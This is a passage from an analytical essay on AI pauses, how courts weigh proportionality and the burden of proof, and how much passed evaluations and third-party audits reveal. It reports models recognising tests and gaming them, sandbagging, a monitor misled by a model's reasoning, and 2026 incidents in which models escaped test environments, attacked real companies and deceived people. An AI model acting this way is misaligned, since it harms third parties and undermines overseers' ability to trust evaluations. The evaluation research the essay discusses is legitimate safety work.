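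Under this rule, a court could uphold the AI pause or strike it down on the same 60% estimate. A government that had modelled the proposed audits and could explain where they were likely to miss something might persuade the court that its conclusion was reasonable, even if the judges were inclined to disagree. The eighteen-month limit would help its case. A government that only pointed out that nobody had measured the audits would probably lose, because it would have offered no analysis of the alternative.

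American free-speech law is the most demanding of the four. *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000) concerned a law that made cable companies either scramble sexual channels completely or show them only late at night, because sound and pictures from badly scrambled channels were reaching children. Playboy pointed to a milder rule in the same statute, which let any household have a channel blocked free of charge. Fewer than one household in 200 had asked for this, which the government took as proof that the milder rule did not work. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four, reasoning that few parents might have known about the option, or few might have thought they had a problem. It held that when somebody offers a plausible, less restrictive alternative, the government has to prove that it will be ineffective, and that showing that blocking "may not go perfectly every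 time" is not enough.

The court went further in *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004). Congress had made it a crime for commercial websites to let children see certain sexual material, and the challengers proposed filtering software on home computers instead. Everyone accepted that filters let some harmful pages through and wrongly block others. The majority replied that the government has to show that an alternative is less effective than the challenged law, not just that it has flaws. Filters might even be better, since they also block foreign websites, which by one estimate carried 40% of the material.

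The AI pause would fall under this rule. The government would have to prove that audits were less effective than a pause, and the judges think audits probably are not. The developer could also use the point about foreign websites, because a country can require audits of every model sold there but cannot forbid training abroad. The government's best reply would come from Justice Breyer, who dissented in both cases. He wrote in *Ashcroft* that filters were already part of the situation Congress was trying to improve, so they were not really an alternative to legislation. Similarly, if the developer offered only the audits companies had already promised in the White House Accord, it would be proposing that the government do nothing.

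The developer might not be able to invoke this rule, however, since it applies to laws that restrict speech because of its content, and no settled doctrine treats training a large model as speech. American courts review ordinary business regulation far more leniently, and a challenger must rule out every conceivable justification for it. The strict rule has narrowed even for sexual material online. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied a test that does not require the least restrictive means and upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages.

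Given the same 60% estimate, a German court would therefore uphold the pause, while an American court would strike it down under free-speech law. In the other two systems, the result would depend on how much protection the government had chosen and how carefully it had studied audits. A ruling that a pause was lawful would be only weak evidence about whether audits would have worked.

Another reason not to read too much into such a ruling is that courts defer to legislatures partly because elected politicians have the better claim to make uncertain choices. A legislature deciding whether to pause AI can't defer to itself. If it can say only that its forecast about audits is tenable, a court should leave the pause alone, but the legislature still has to decide whether the forecast is right.

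### The dispute over emergencies

Some scholars think courts ask too much of governments in a crisis. Ondřejek and Horák (2024), in *Proportionality during Times of Crisis*, trace the problem to a principle that judges apply in normal times, *in dubio pro libertate*, which means that cases of doubt should be decided in favor of liberty. One of their examples is a German regional court that in July 2020 struck down a rule requiring slaughterhouse workers to take two Covid-19 tests a week. The judges thought the authorities could have exempted workers who rarely met colleagues, or tested people only for a particular reason, such as a return from holiday. But as Ondřejek and Horák point out, the judges knew only that these rules were milder, and could not have known how well they would protect public health.

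Ondřejek and Horák propose a "precautionary application" of proportionality. The steps of the test stay the same, but in an emergency a court strikes down a measure only if it is manifestly unsuitable, unnecessary or disproportionate. At the necessity step, the measure stands unless the available evidence makes it very likely that a milder one would be at least as effective. Review becomes stricter as more data become available, so a rule that passes in the first month of a pandemic may fail a year later. The government still has to show that its measure is really aimed at the crisis. Ondřejek and Horák leave open who would formally bear the burden of proof at each step.

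They define an emergency by how little anyone knows about an impending disaster and how serious its consequences might be. AI in 2026 could meet both criteria. Under their test, the 60% estimate would not help the developer, because 60% falls short of "very likely".

The proposal is easier to defend for a pandemic than for AI, because it relies on uncertainty shrinking. Scientists learned within months how Covid-19 spread, partly because so many people were catching it. An AI pause would stop developers from building the systems needed to test whether the audits work. Auditors could keep practising on existing models, and a sensible government would pay them to do so, but their results might not carry over to more capable ones. The doubt that justified the pause in its first month could therefore remain in its third year, and the stricter review that Ondřejek and Horák promise might never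 come.

Their reasoning about seriousness is also open to question. They write that the less we know about a disaster, the more severe the consequences we should expect if nobody acts. Ignorance widens the range of possible outcomes but does not by itself make the bad ones more likely. A government that reasoned this way about AI could treat its own lack of research as evidence of danger.

In *Beyond the Principle of Proportionality* (2023), Sánchez Barroso argues that when the facts are unknown, nobody can complete the necessity step with enough certainty. In early 2020 neither governments nor courts could say how well a general lockdown worked compared with softer rules, because no one had tried one before. He thinks deferring to the government can shift the burden of proof to the people whose rights are restricted. They would have to show with enough certainty that a measure was excessive,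 when the government had adopted it precisely because nobody was certain, which he calls "a negative proof almost impossible to achieve".

The developer in our example would face much the same difficulty. To show that audits rarely miss dangerous systems, it would need dangerous systems to test the auditors on.

Sánchez Barroso prefers that legislatures decide in advance which information counts when experts cannot settle the facts. Under an optimistic rule, officials assume the lowest risk that the evidence allows, and under a pessimistic rule they assume the highest. He gives the example of Covid-19, where scientists could not say at first whether people without symptoms could spread the virus. Restrictions on healthy-looking people would be proportionate if officials assumed that they could, and excessive if officials assumed that they could not. Since science did not favour either assumption,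 he regards the choice as political and wants elected politicians to make it openly, for a whole field at once.

He would add procedural duties, including obtaining expert assessments that courts can check for consistency, updating the data on fixed dates and separately justifying how long a restriction lasts. These seem useful whichever way the burden falls. A rule for AI set in advance would stop a government from being pessimistic about audits while being optimistic about whether other countries would respect a pause, though the disagreement about audits would remain.

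### Inductive risk

The philosopher of science Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that how strong the evidence for a hypothesis needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, he reasoned, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. In his example, we rightly demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than we do that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

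The philosopher Carl Hempel called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), argued that scientists face this risk well before they reach a final conclusion. In one of her cases, different pathologists examined the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and over the years they counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline, and a pathologist who feared missing a cancer more than causing needless regulation had reason to count them. AI evaluators make a similar choice when they decide how often a model must succeed at a task before they report the ability as dangerous.

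Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. An auditor could perhaps follow this advice, but a government can't, because it has to either impose the pause or not.

How sure a government should be that audits are good enough before choosing them over a pause depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that audits would protect the public as well as the pause. Let *A* be the harm of relying on audits if they turn out to be worse, and *B* the harm of imposing a pause when audits would have been enough. Relying on audits has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *A*, and pausing has an expected harm of *p* × *B*, so audits are the better choice when *p* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *B*). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the government only needs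 to think that audits are probably good enough. If wrongly relying on audits is nine times as harmful as an unnecessary pause, it needs to be more than 90% sure.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that inadequate audits would add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that kills ten million people. Then *A* is 100,000 deaths on average. At *p* = 60%, the government should pause unless a needless pause would do more harm than about 67,000 deaths. It could do that much harm, because about 60 million people die every year. If an eighteen-month pause delayed medical advances that would have prevented one death in a thousand, about 90,000 more people would die, and audits would be the better choice.

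Inductive risk therefore supports a high standard of proof for audits only if trusting them wrongly is much worse than pausing needlessly. Many people believe it is, but they need to support that belief with estimates of both harms. Inductive risk also doesn't justify discounting audits further for being uncertain. A demand for 90% confidence already accounts for the harm of mistakes, so a further discount would be the double counting that Manson warned about.

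### The Statement on Superintelligence

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, puts the burden of proof on developers. It defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing it until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

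The statement does not specify who must produce this consensus, but in practice the work would fall to whoever wants to build the technology. The standard is higher than that of any of the four courts. Even if a developer could clearly establish to a German judge that its audits were as good as a pause, a large minority of scientists might remain unconvinced, and under the statement their doubts could be enough to keep the prohibition in place.

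One objection is that nobody could meet such a demand. A drug company also has to prove that its product is safe before selling it, but it may make the drug and test it on a few volunteers, then on more. The statement would prohibit development, so the evidence would have to come from theory and from weaker systems, which might behave differently. Researchers already disagree about what today's models are doing, so they seem unlikely to reach a consensus about systems that do not exist. Sánchez Barroso identified the same difficulty with proving that something is disproportionate. The EU's judges avoided the opposite mistake when they refused to make governments prove that no conceivable alternative would work.

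Supporters of the prohibition can reply that the proof is difficult because no one understands the technology well, and that if developers cannot show that superintelligence would be controllable, perhaps they should not build it. Inductive risk strengthens this reply, because wrongly judging superintelligence to be controllable could kill everyone. But if developers can never meet the burden of proof, a conditional prohibition becomes a permanent one. At the balancing step, its supporters would then have to justify losing the technology's benefits permanently, not just for the length of a pause.

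## Detection power: what a passed evaluation shows

Most of the evidence about a particular AI system will come from testing it, whoever carries the burden of proof. If the system passes, its developer will offer the result as a reason to let the work continue. The strength of that reason depends on the test's detection power. Premise 3 of the argument for discounting audits is that nobody has established how high that power is. By late 2026 researchers had some evidence about it, including from a few experiments in which they hid a fault in a model and checked who could find it.

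### From a pass to a probability

Statisticians describe a pass-or-fail test with two numbers. Sensitivity, or detection power, is the share of dangerous systems that the test flags. The false alarm rate is the share of safe systems that it flags. A test with 80% sensitivity misses one dangerous system in five.

A regulator wants to know how likely a system that passed is to be dangerous. This also depends on the prior, which is the probability that the system was dangerous before testing. Suppose developers submit 1,000 systems, of which 100 are dangerous, and the false alarm rate is 10%. At 80% sensitivity, 20 of the dangerous systems pass, as do 810 of the 900 safe ones, so about 2.4% of the 830 systems that pass are dangerous. At 50% sensitivity, 50 dangerous systems pass with the same 810 safe ones, and the share of passing systems that are dangerous rises to about 5.8%.

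In general, if *d* is the prior, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false alarm rate, the probability that a system is dangerous after a pass is

*d*(1 − *s*) / (*d*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*))

| Sensitivity | Dangerous systems that pass, out of 100 | Chance that a system is dangerous after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 20 | 2.4% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.8% |
| 10% | 90 | 10% |

In the last row the test flags safe and dangerous systems equally often, so a pass gives the regulator no information.

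The prior matters as much as the test. At 80% sensitivity, a pass lowers a 1% prior to about 0.2%, but it lowers a 50% prior only to 18%. Two people with these priors could agree on everything about the test and still disagree about whether to release the system.

A test of unknown sensitivity can still be informative. Suppose a regulator thinks the sensitivity could be anything from 10% to 100%, with all values equally likely. On average, such a test misses 45% of dangerous systems, and a pass lowers the chance that a system is dangerous from 10% to 5.3%, which would hardly satisfy a regulator worried about catastrophe.

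Testers can raise a test's sensitivity by flagging systems on weaker evidence, but more safe systems will also fail. A test that failed every system would have perfect sensitivity, but requiring systems to pass it would amount to banning them all.

### Clean runs and rare failures

In many evaluations, testers run a model through a task hundreds of times and count the failures instead of recording a simple pass or fail. If there are no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the true failure rate. Suppose the model fails with probability *p* on each run, independently of the others. The chance of *n* clean runs is then (1 − *p*) to the power *n*, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. So after *n* clean runs, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which is about 1% for 300 runs.

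A 1% limit is far too high for a catastrophic failure. Testers would need three million clean runs to lower the limit to one in a million. If people gave the model a hundred million tasks a day, a failure rate of one in a million would still produce a hundred failures daily.

The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a similar argument about safety-critical software in 1993. The target for the most critical aircraft systems was about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would have to watch such a system run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini also considered someone who has no strong initial opinion about a program and sees it run for a thousand hours without failing. That person can give only about even odds that it will run for another thousand. They concluded that testing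 could not establish this level of reliability before the software went into service, and they doubted that other available evidence could fill the gap.

A developer can test AI in bulk more easily because it can run thousands of copies of a model at once. But the rule of three assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted in Willison (2025), describes a set of tests made up of many similar variants of just three scenarios. A model that behaves well in one variant will probably behave well in the next, so a thousand clean runs of this kind might provide little more evidence than three independent ones.

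### Why finding an ability proves more than not finding it

Rare failures matter less when testers are measuring what a model can do. If the model breaks into a well-defended computer even once during a test, it has that ability, and testers can confirm the break-in. False alarms about abilities should therefore be rare. The model may have memorised the answer to a published exercise, but testers can rule this out by setting a new one.

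A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Nobody can try every way of asking. In the example of the 1,000 systems, cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to zero would mean that every flagged system was dangerous. But the chance that a system that passed is dangerous would fall only from 2.4% to 2.2%.

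Evaluations have found dangerous abilities, and developers have acted on the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a "striking leap" in the model's scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. According to thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, a public release would have given anyone with a credit card access to previously unknown flaws in essentially all the world's software, including every major operating system and browser. OpenAI's GPT-2 was the only earlier model that a developer had at first kept from the public altogether. Anthropic had a specific finding, whereas OpenAI, as thezvi points out, had acted out of general caution, without knowing what the model could do.

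Two months later, Anthropic used the same kind of evidence to decide who could use which version of a model. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two versions of one underlying model. The public got Fable 5, which has safeguards that pass questions on some topics to a weaker model. These safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of the requests they caught were harmless. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions.

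These cases are good evidence that capability evaluations can find a serious danger, and that a company will sometimes hold back a product as a result. They don't show how sensitive the evaluations are, because nobody knows how many dangerous abilities the same tests missed.

### Abilities that testers fail to bring out

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Evaluators who do it badly will underestimate the model's abilities. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) examined techniques for improving a finished model, such as better prompting and giving it tools. It estimated that most of them raised scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost. A model could therefore pass an evaluation for a dangerous ability and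 acquire that ability months later, when somebody finds a better way to use the model.

In April 2025, more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that they broadly agreed that the tests then available could not prove that a model lacked a particular dangerous ability or tendency. It gives the example of a system that would explain how to build a bomb if the user made the request in an unusual format. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release.

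Song and colleagues also describe weaknesses in what AI tests measure. A score may reflect skill at taking tests more than the ability in question, and it may not carry over to real use. When a test targets something abstract, such as a tendency to deceive, it may measure something else. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had little reason to criticize their own companies' tests.

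Measurement has not obviously become easier since April 2025. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, compares models with people by recording how long human experts need for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human experts' time, that it can complete about half the time.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model could already do nearly all the tasks in the set. Few of the tasks were very long, and METR often had to guess how long those would take people. The choice of statistical method also mattered more as models approached the top of the scale. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that spring, which lowered the time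 horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less.

On 20 November METR published an update with harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state their main finding in its title, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and add there that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes some of the additions, including tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and tasks that require judgment. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results are a little reassuring for anyone who worries about AI automating AI research. But they show only that METR did not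 find these abilities, and better elicitation could still reveal them.

Nine days after the update, an outsider, ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. METR had averaged the times of the people who succeeded and treated the average as exact. Taking failed human attempts into account raised models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Their doubling time was much steadier, changing by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the doubling time.

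Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the scale is uneven. For AI systems, tasks that take people half an hour are barely harder than tasks that take people two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

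METR's measurements are thus better at showing how fast abilities are growing than whether a particular model has crossed a line. If a law required a licence for models with a time horizon above 40 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether Claude Opus 4.6 needed one. The error may matter less than it seems when progress is so fast. Newsroom America reports a doubling time of four months, and at that rate an error of a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress. A regulator could allow for the error by dividing the limit by 2.3, though this would catch some models too early.

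### Models that recognise a test

A different problem is evaluation awareness, which is when a model recognises that it is probably being tested. If the model then behaves better than it would in real use, a good result may be weak evidence of how it will behave there. This mainly threatens alignment evaluations, which test how a model tends to behave, but it would also undermine capability evaluations if a model deliberately performed below its ability.

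Developers have known about the problem for some time. In the passage Willison quotes, Anthropic explains why it did not publish full results for Haiku 4.5 on scenarios designed to tempt the model into serious crimes such as blackmail. The model had often written that the scenario looked like a test, and Anthropic suspected that it recognised the other scenarios as tests without saying so. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to show what the model would do in a real emergency.

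Evaluation awareness has also risen in other developers' models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports on a study by Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, which gave Chinese models a test originally from Anthropic. The test uses fictional scenarios that threaten a model's goals or its continued operation. Over a few months, Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level. Claude 4.5 Opus scored close to 80% for evaluation awareness, and *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) gives 60% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

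Anthropic's newer models also write about being tested more often. The company found that Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more than its predecessors, and said that Mythos 5's awareness was not always visible in what it wrote. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity to look for signs that the model was treating a situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that these signs appeared in 43% of the transcripts from automated behavioural tests. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%. These percentages are not comparable with Neo Research's scores, which come from a different test.

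Cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. In the worst case, a test catches none of the dangerous models that recognise it. If it catches 80% of those that don't, and 43% recognise it, its sensitivity falls from 80% to about 46%, and the chance that a model that passes is dangerous rises from 2.4% to 6.3%. If recognising the test doesn't change how dangerous models behave, that chance stays at 2.4%.

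A model that knows it is being tested could even look worse than it is, if it takes risks because it believes nothing in the test is real. Something like this seems to have happened in 2026, but the models were wrong about what was real.

### The 2026 testing incidents

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then checked its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. In these exercises, the model was told to find a secret on another machine and that it had no internet access. It did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding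 between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the exercises.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour, then used login details from one of them to get into a security company. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped after identifying the company as real. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the attacks.

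Anthropic's first review missed a fourth incident, from January, because it had overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. In July, it had judged the incidents it had already found to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models had discounted good evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued the task recklessly. It also concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

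Anthropic itself documented this false negative. Before releasing Mythos 5, it had rated the model's behaviour roughly level with that of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, although it noted that Mythos 5 sometimes acted recklessly. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person. Opus 4.8 did so in 39% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% respectively. Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had not revealed a problem this severe.

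It is hard to know what the 82% means for ordinary use. The automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and whenever a model did serious harm, it had written that at least part of the situation was fake, which was true in the simulation. Anthropic does not know how often similar conditions arise in deployment, but it believes such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to carry out a cyberattack. If the behaviour did arise, released products have safeguards that the tests lacked, which would add a layer of defence.

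The incidents also show the limits of running more tests. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and at that rate testers would need roughly 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such run. Yet Mythos 5 misbehaved in most runs of an exercise Anthropic built later, which mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic had never before tried a cybersecurity exercise with that combination. The misbehaviour was rare in the original tests because those circumstances were rare. A few hundred runs of the new exercise would have been more useful than another hundred thousand of the old ones.

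All this has changed Anthropic's decisions. It stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day of its review, and later added the new scenarios to the tests each model must go through before release. It also raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low".

But the tests themselves caused some of the harm. Evaluators usually switch off a model's cybersecurity safeguards to measure what it can do without them, which they don't yet know before release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI. Its staff had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. An evaluation can put other people at risk, even though it restricts developers very little.

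Better isolation would remove much of this risk. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But OpenAI's environment was isolated, and its models got out through a previously unknown flaw. A pause would help only if it covered the right activity. Pausing the release of new models would still let developers run these tests, while pausing training would leave fewer new models to test.

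### Planted faults

Most of this evidence comes from cases where nobody knows how many dangers there were to find. Researchers can avoid this problem and measure detection power directly by planting a fault in a model and asking people who don't know what the fault is to look for it.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported such an exercise in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three found it, but the fourth, which could converse with the model but had no access to its inner workings or training data, did not.

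Success by three out of four teams is much better evidence than a company's opinion of its own tests, but the sample is very small. If teams with full access found this kind of fault only 37% of the time, three such teams would still all succeed about once in twenty exercises, so the result does not rule out a rate that low with 95% confidence. All the teams also studied the same model, and they knew they were taking part in an exercise, which gave them a reason to keep looking. None of them received a model without a hidden aim, so the exercise did not measure the false alarm rate.

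The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, also from 2025, filled that last gap. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, which is the most direct threat to a capability evaluation. One group of researchers trained some models to sandbag and left others normal, and another group tried to tell them apart but could not do so reliably. Further training brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the normal models too, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. A regulator could still find this method useful, because safety often depends on how capable the model is, whether or not it was sandbagging.

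Anthropic used a planted fault in its work on the 2026 incidents. It built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and ran it on eight of its production models, none of which attacked. It then tested a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat at tasks, and this version attacked in 38% of runs (uncertainty range roughly 26% to 52%). That makes the eight clean results more believable. If runs were independent, a model like the altered one would attack at least once in ten runs about 99% of the time.

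However, one of the eight models with a clean result was Mythos 5, which had already attacked real systems and went on to do severe harm in 82% of runs in the other simulation. The Hugging Face scenario detected the fault that Anthropic had planted but missed one that the company's own training had produced. A test can be excellent for detecting one danger and useless for another, so it has no single sensitivity that a regulator could look up.

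The same study used the real incidents as known faults to test which of Anthropic's monitors would have caught them. Filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests would have stopped all three incidents first reported. A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have caught two, but would probably have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

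Governments could pay for much larger exercises. If auditors examined 29 models with different planted faults and found every fault, the government could be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of such faults. It would also need to include normal models to measure false alarms. Twenty-nine models is a modest number for a state considering a halt to an industry. But a perfect score would apply only to faults like the planted ones. Anthropic did not foresee how serious the misbehaviour in Mythos 5 could become, even though its earlier models had shown milder forms of it.

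## Third-party audits and licences

An auditor can run all of these tests and can also look inside the company. An audit is therefore more likely to find a danger than a test alone, but it can also fail in more ways. The auditor needs access to the evidence and enough independence to report it honestly, and somebody has to act on the report. If each of these three stages succeeds 80% of the time, given that the one before it did, the audit leads to action against only about 51% of dangerous systems. Perfect access and perfect tests would raise that only to 64%.

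### What METR saw at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI itself. It reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the study. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR called its access to this data "unprecedented".

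Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with a clear, gradable goal. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. One piece of evidence was an index combining many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the same data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that most of them fitted about equally well. METR guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration, but was confident only that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

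In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, which METR was allowed to read for its audit, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

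No reader of the public document could have discovered this, so it is evidence that access helps. But Anthropic had given METR the private version, and the two versions differed more in emphasis than in substance, so we can learn little from the case about whether METR would have noticed something Anthropic wanted to hide.

Anthropic also controlled how much access METR had. It could decline individual requests, and Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

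Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published assessment. METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it, and it did both. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the material removed. METR said that readers therefore had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

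Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The explanation makes some sense, since publishing methods for faster AI research would add to the danger METR was there to measure. But it is also convenient for a company with commercial secrets, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive mattered.

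Brundage and colleagues suggest that the public might receive a redacted report while the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, receives the full one. Giving a regulator the full report could solve part of the problem, but fewer people could catch the auditor's mistakes than if it were public. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team was not unanimous, so a second group of experts might well have interpreted it differently.

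### How far present practice falls short

METR's shorter reviews are examples of ordinary audits. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed it off. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew solely on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

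These reviews seem to belong at the first of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose. An auditor at that level depends heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the second level, the auditor would see more non-public information, take fewer statements on trust and examine risks across the whole company. METR's November assessment came closer to the second level, but it covered only one subject. Most outside assessments don't reach the first level, because they use only public information and products that anyone can buy. Developers that offer more access usually do so under private contracts, and they can influence the timing, the scope and what the auditor may publish.

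Even an auditor with full access needs a standard to check the company against. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the documents in which twelve AI companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" qualified many of the important promises, including promises to pause development.

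If a company promises only to consider something, an auditor can hardly show that it broke the promise. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, which may even encourage developers to promise less and to word their promises vaguely.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests. They also checked only whether commitments were present, not how good they were. Their most useful figure for a legislator is probably 54%, the score of a hypothetical company that copied every rival's best practices. A law could require at least that much now, because at least one company has already put each of those commitments in writing.

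Better promises would still leave a scientific gap. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" has got ahead of the science. Accountants have agreed rules for measuring profit, but nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standard claims about it that an auditor could confirm or refute. If she is right, premise 3 is well supported for the dangers that matter most, and more access would fix the problem only slowly.

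### Who chooses and pays the auditor

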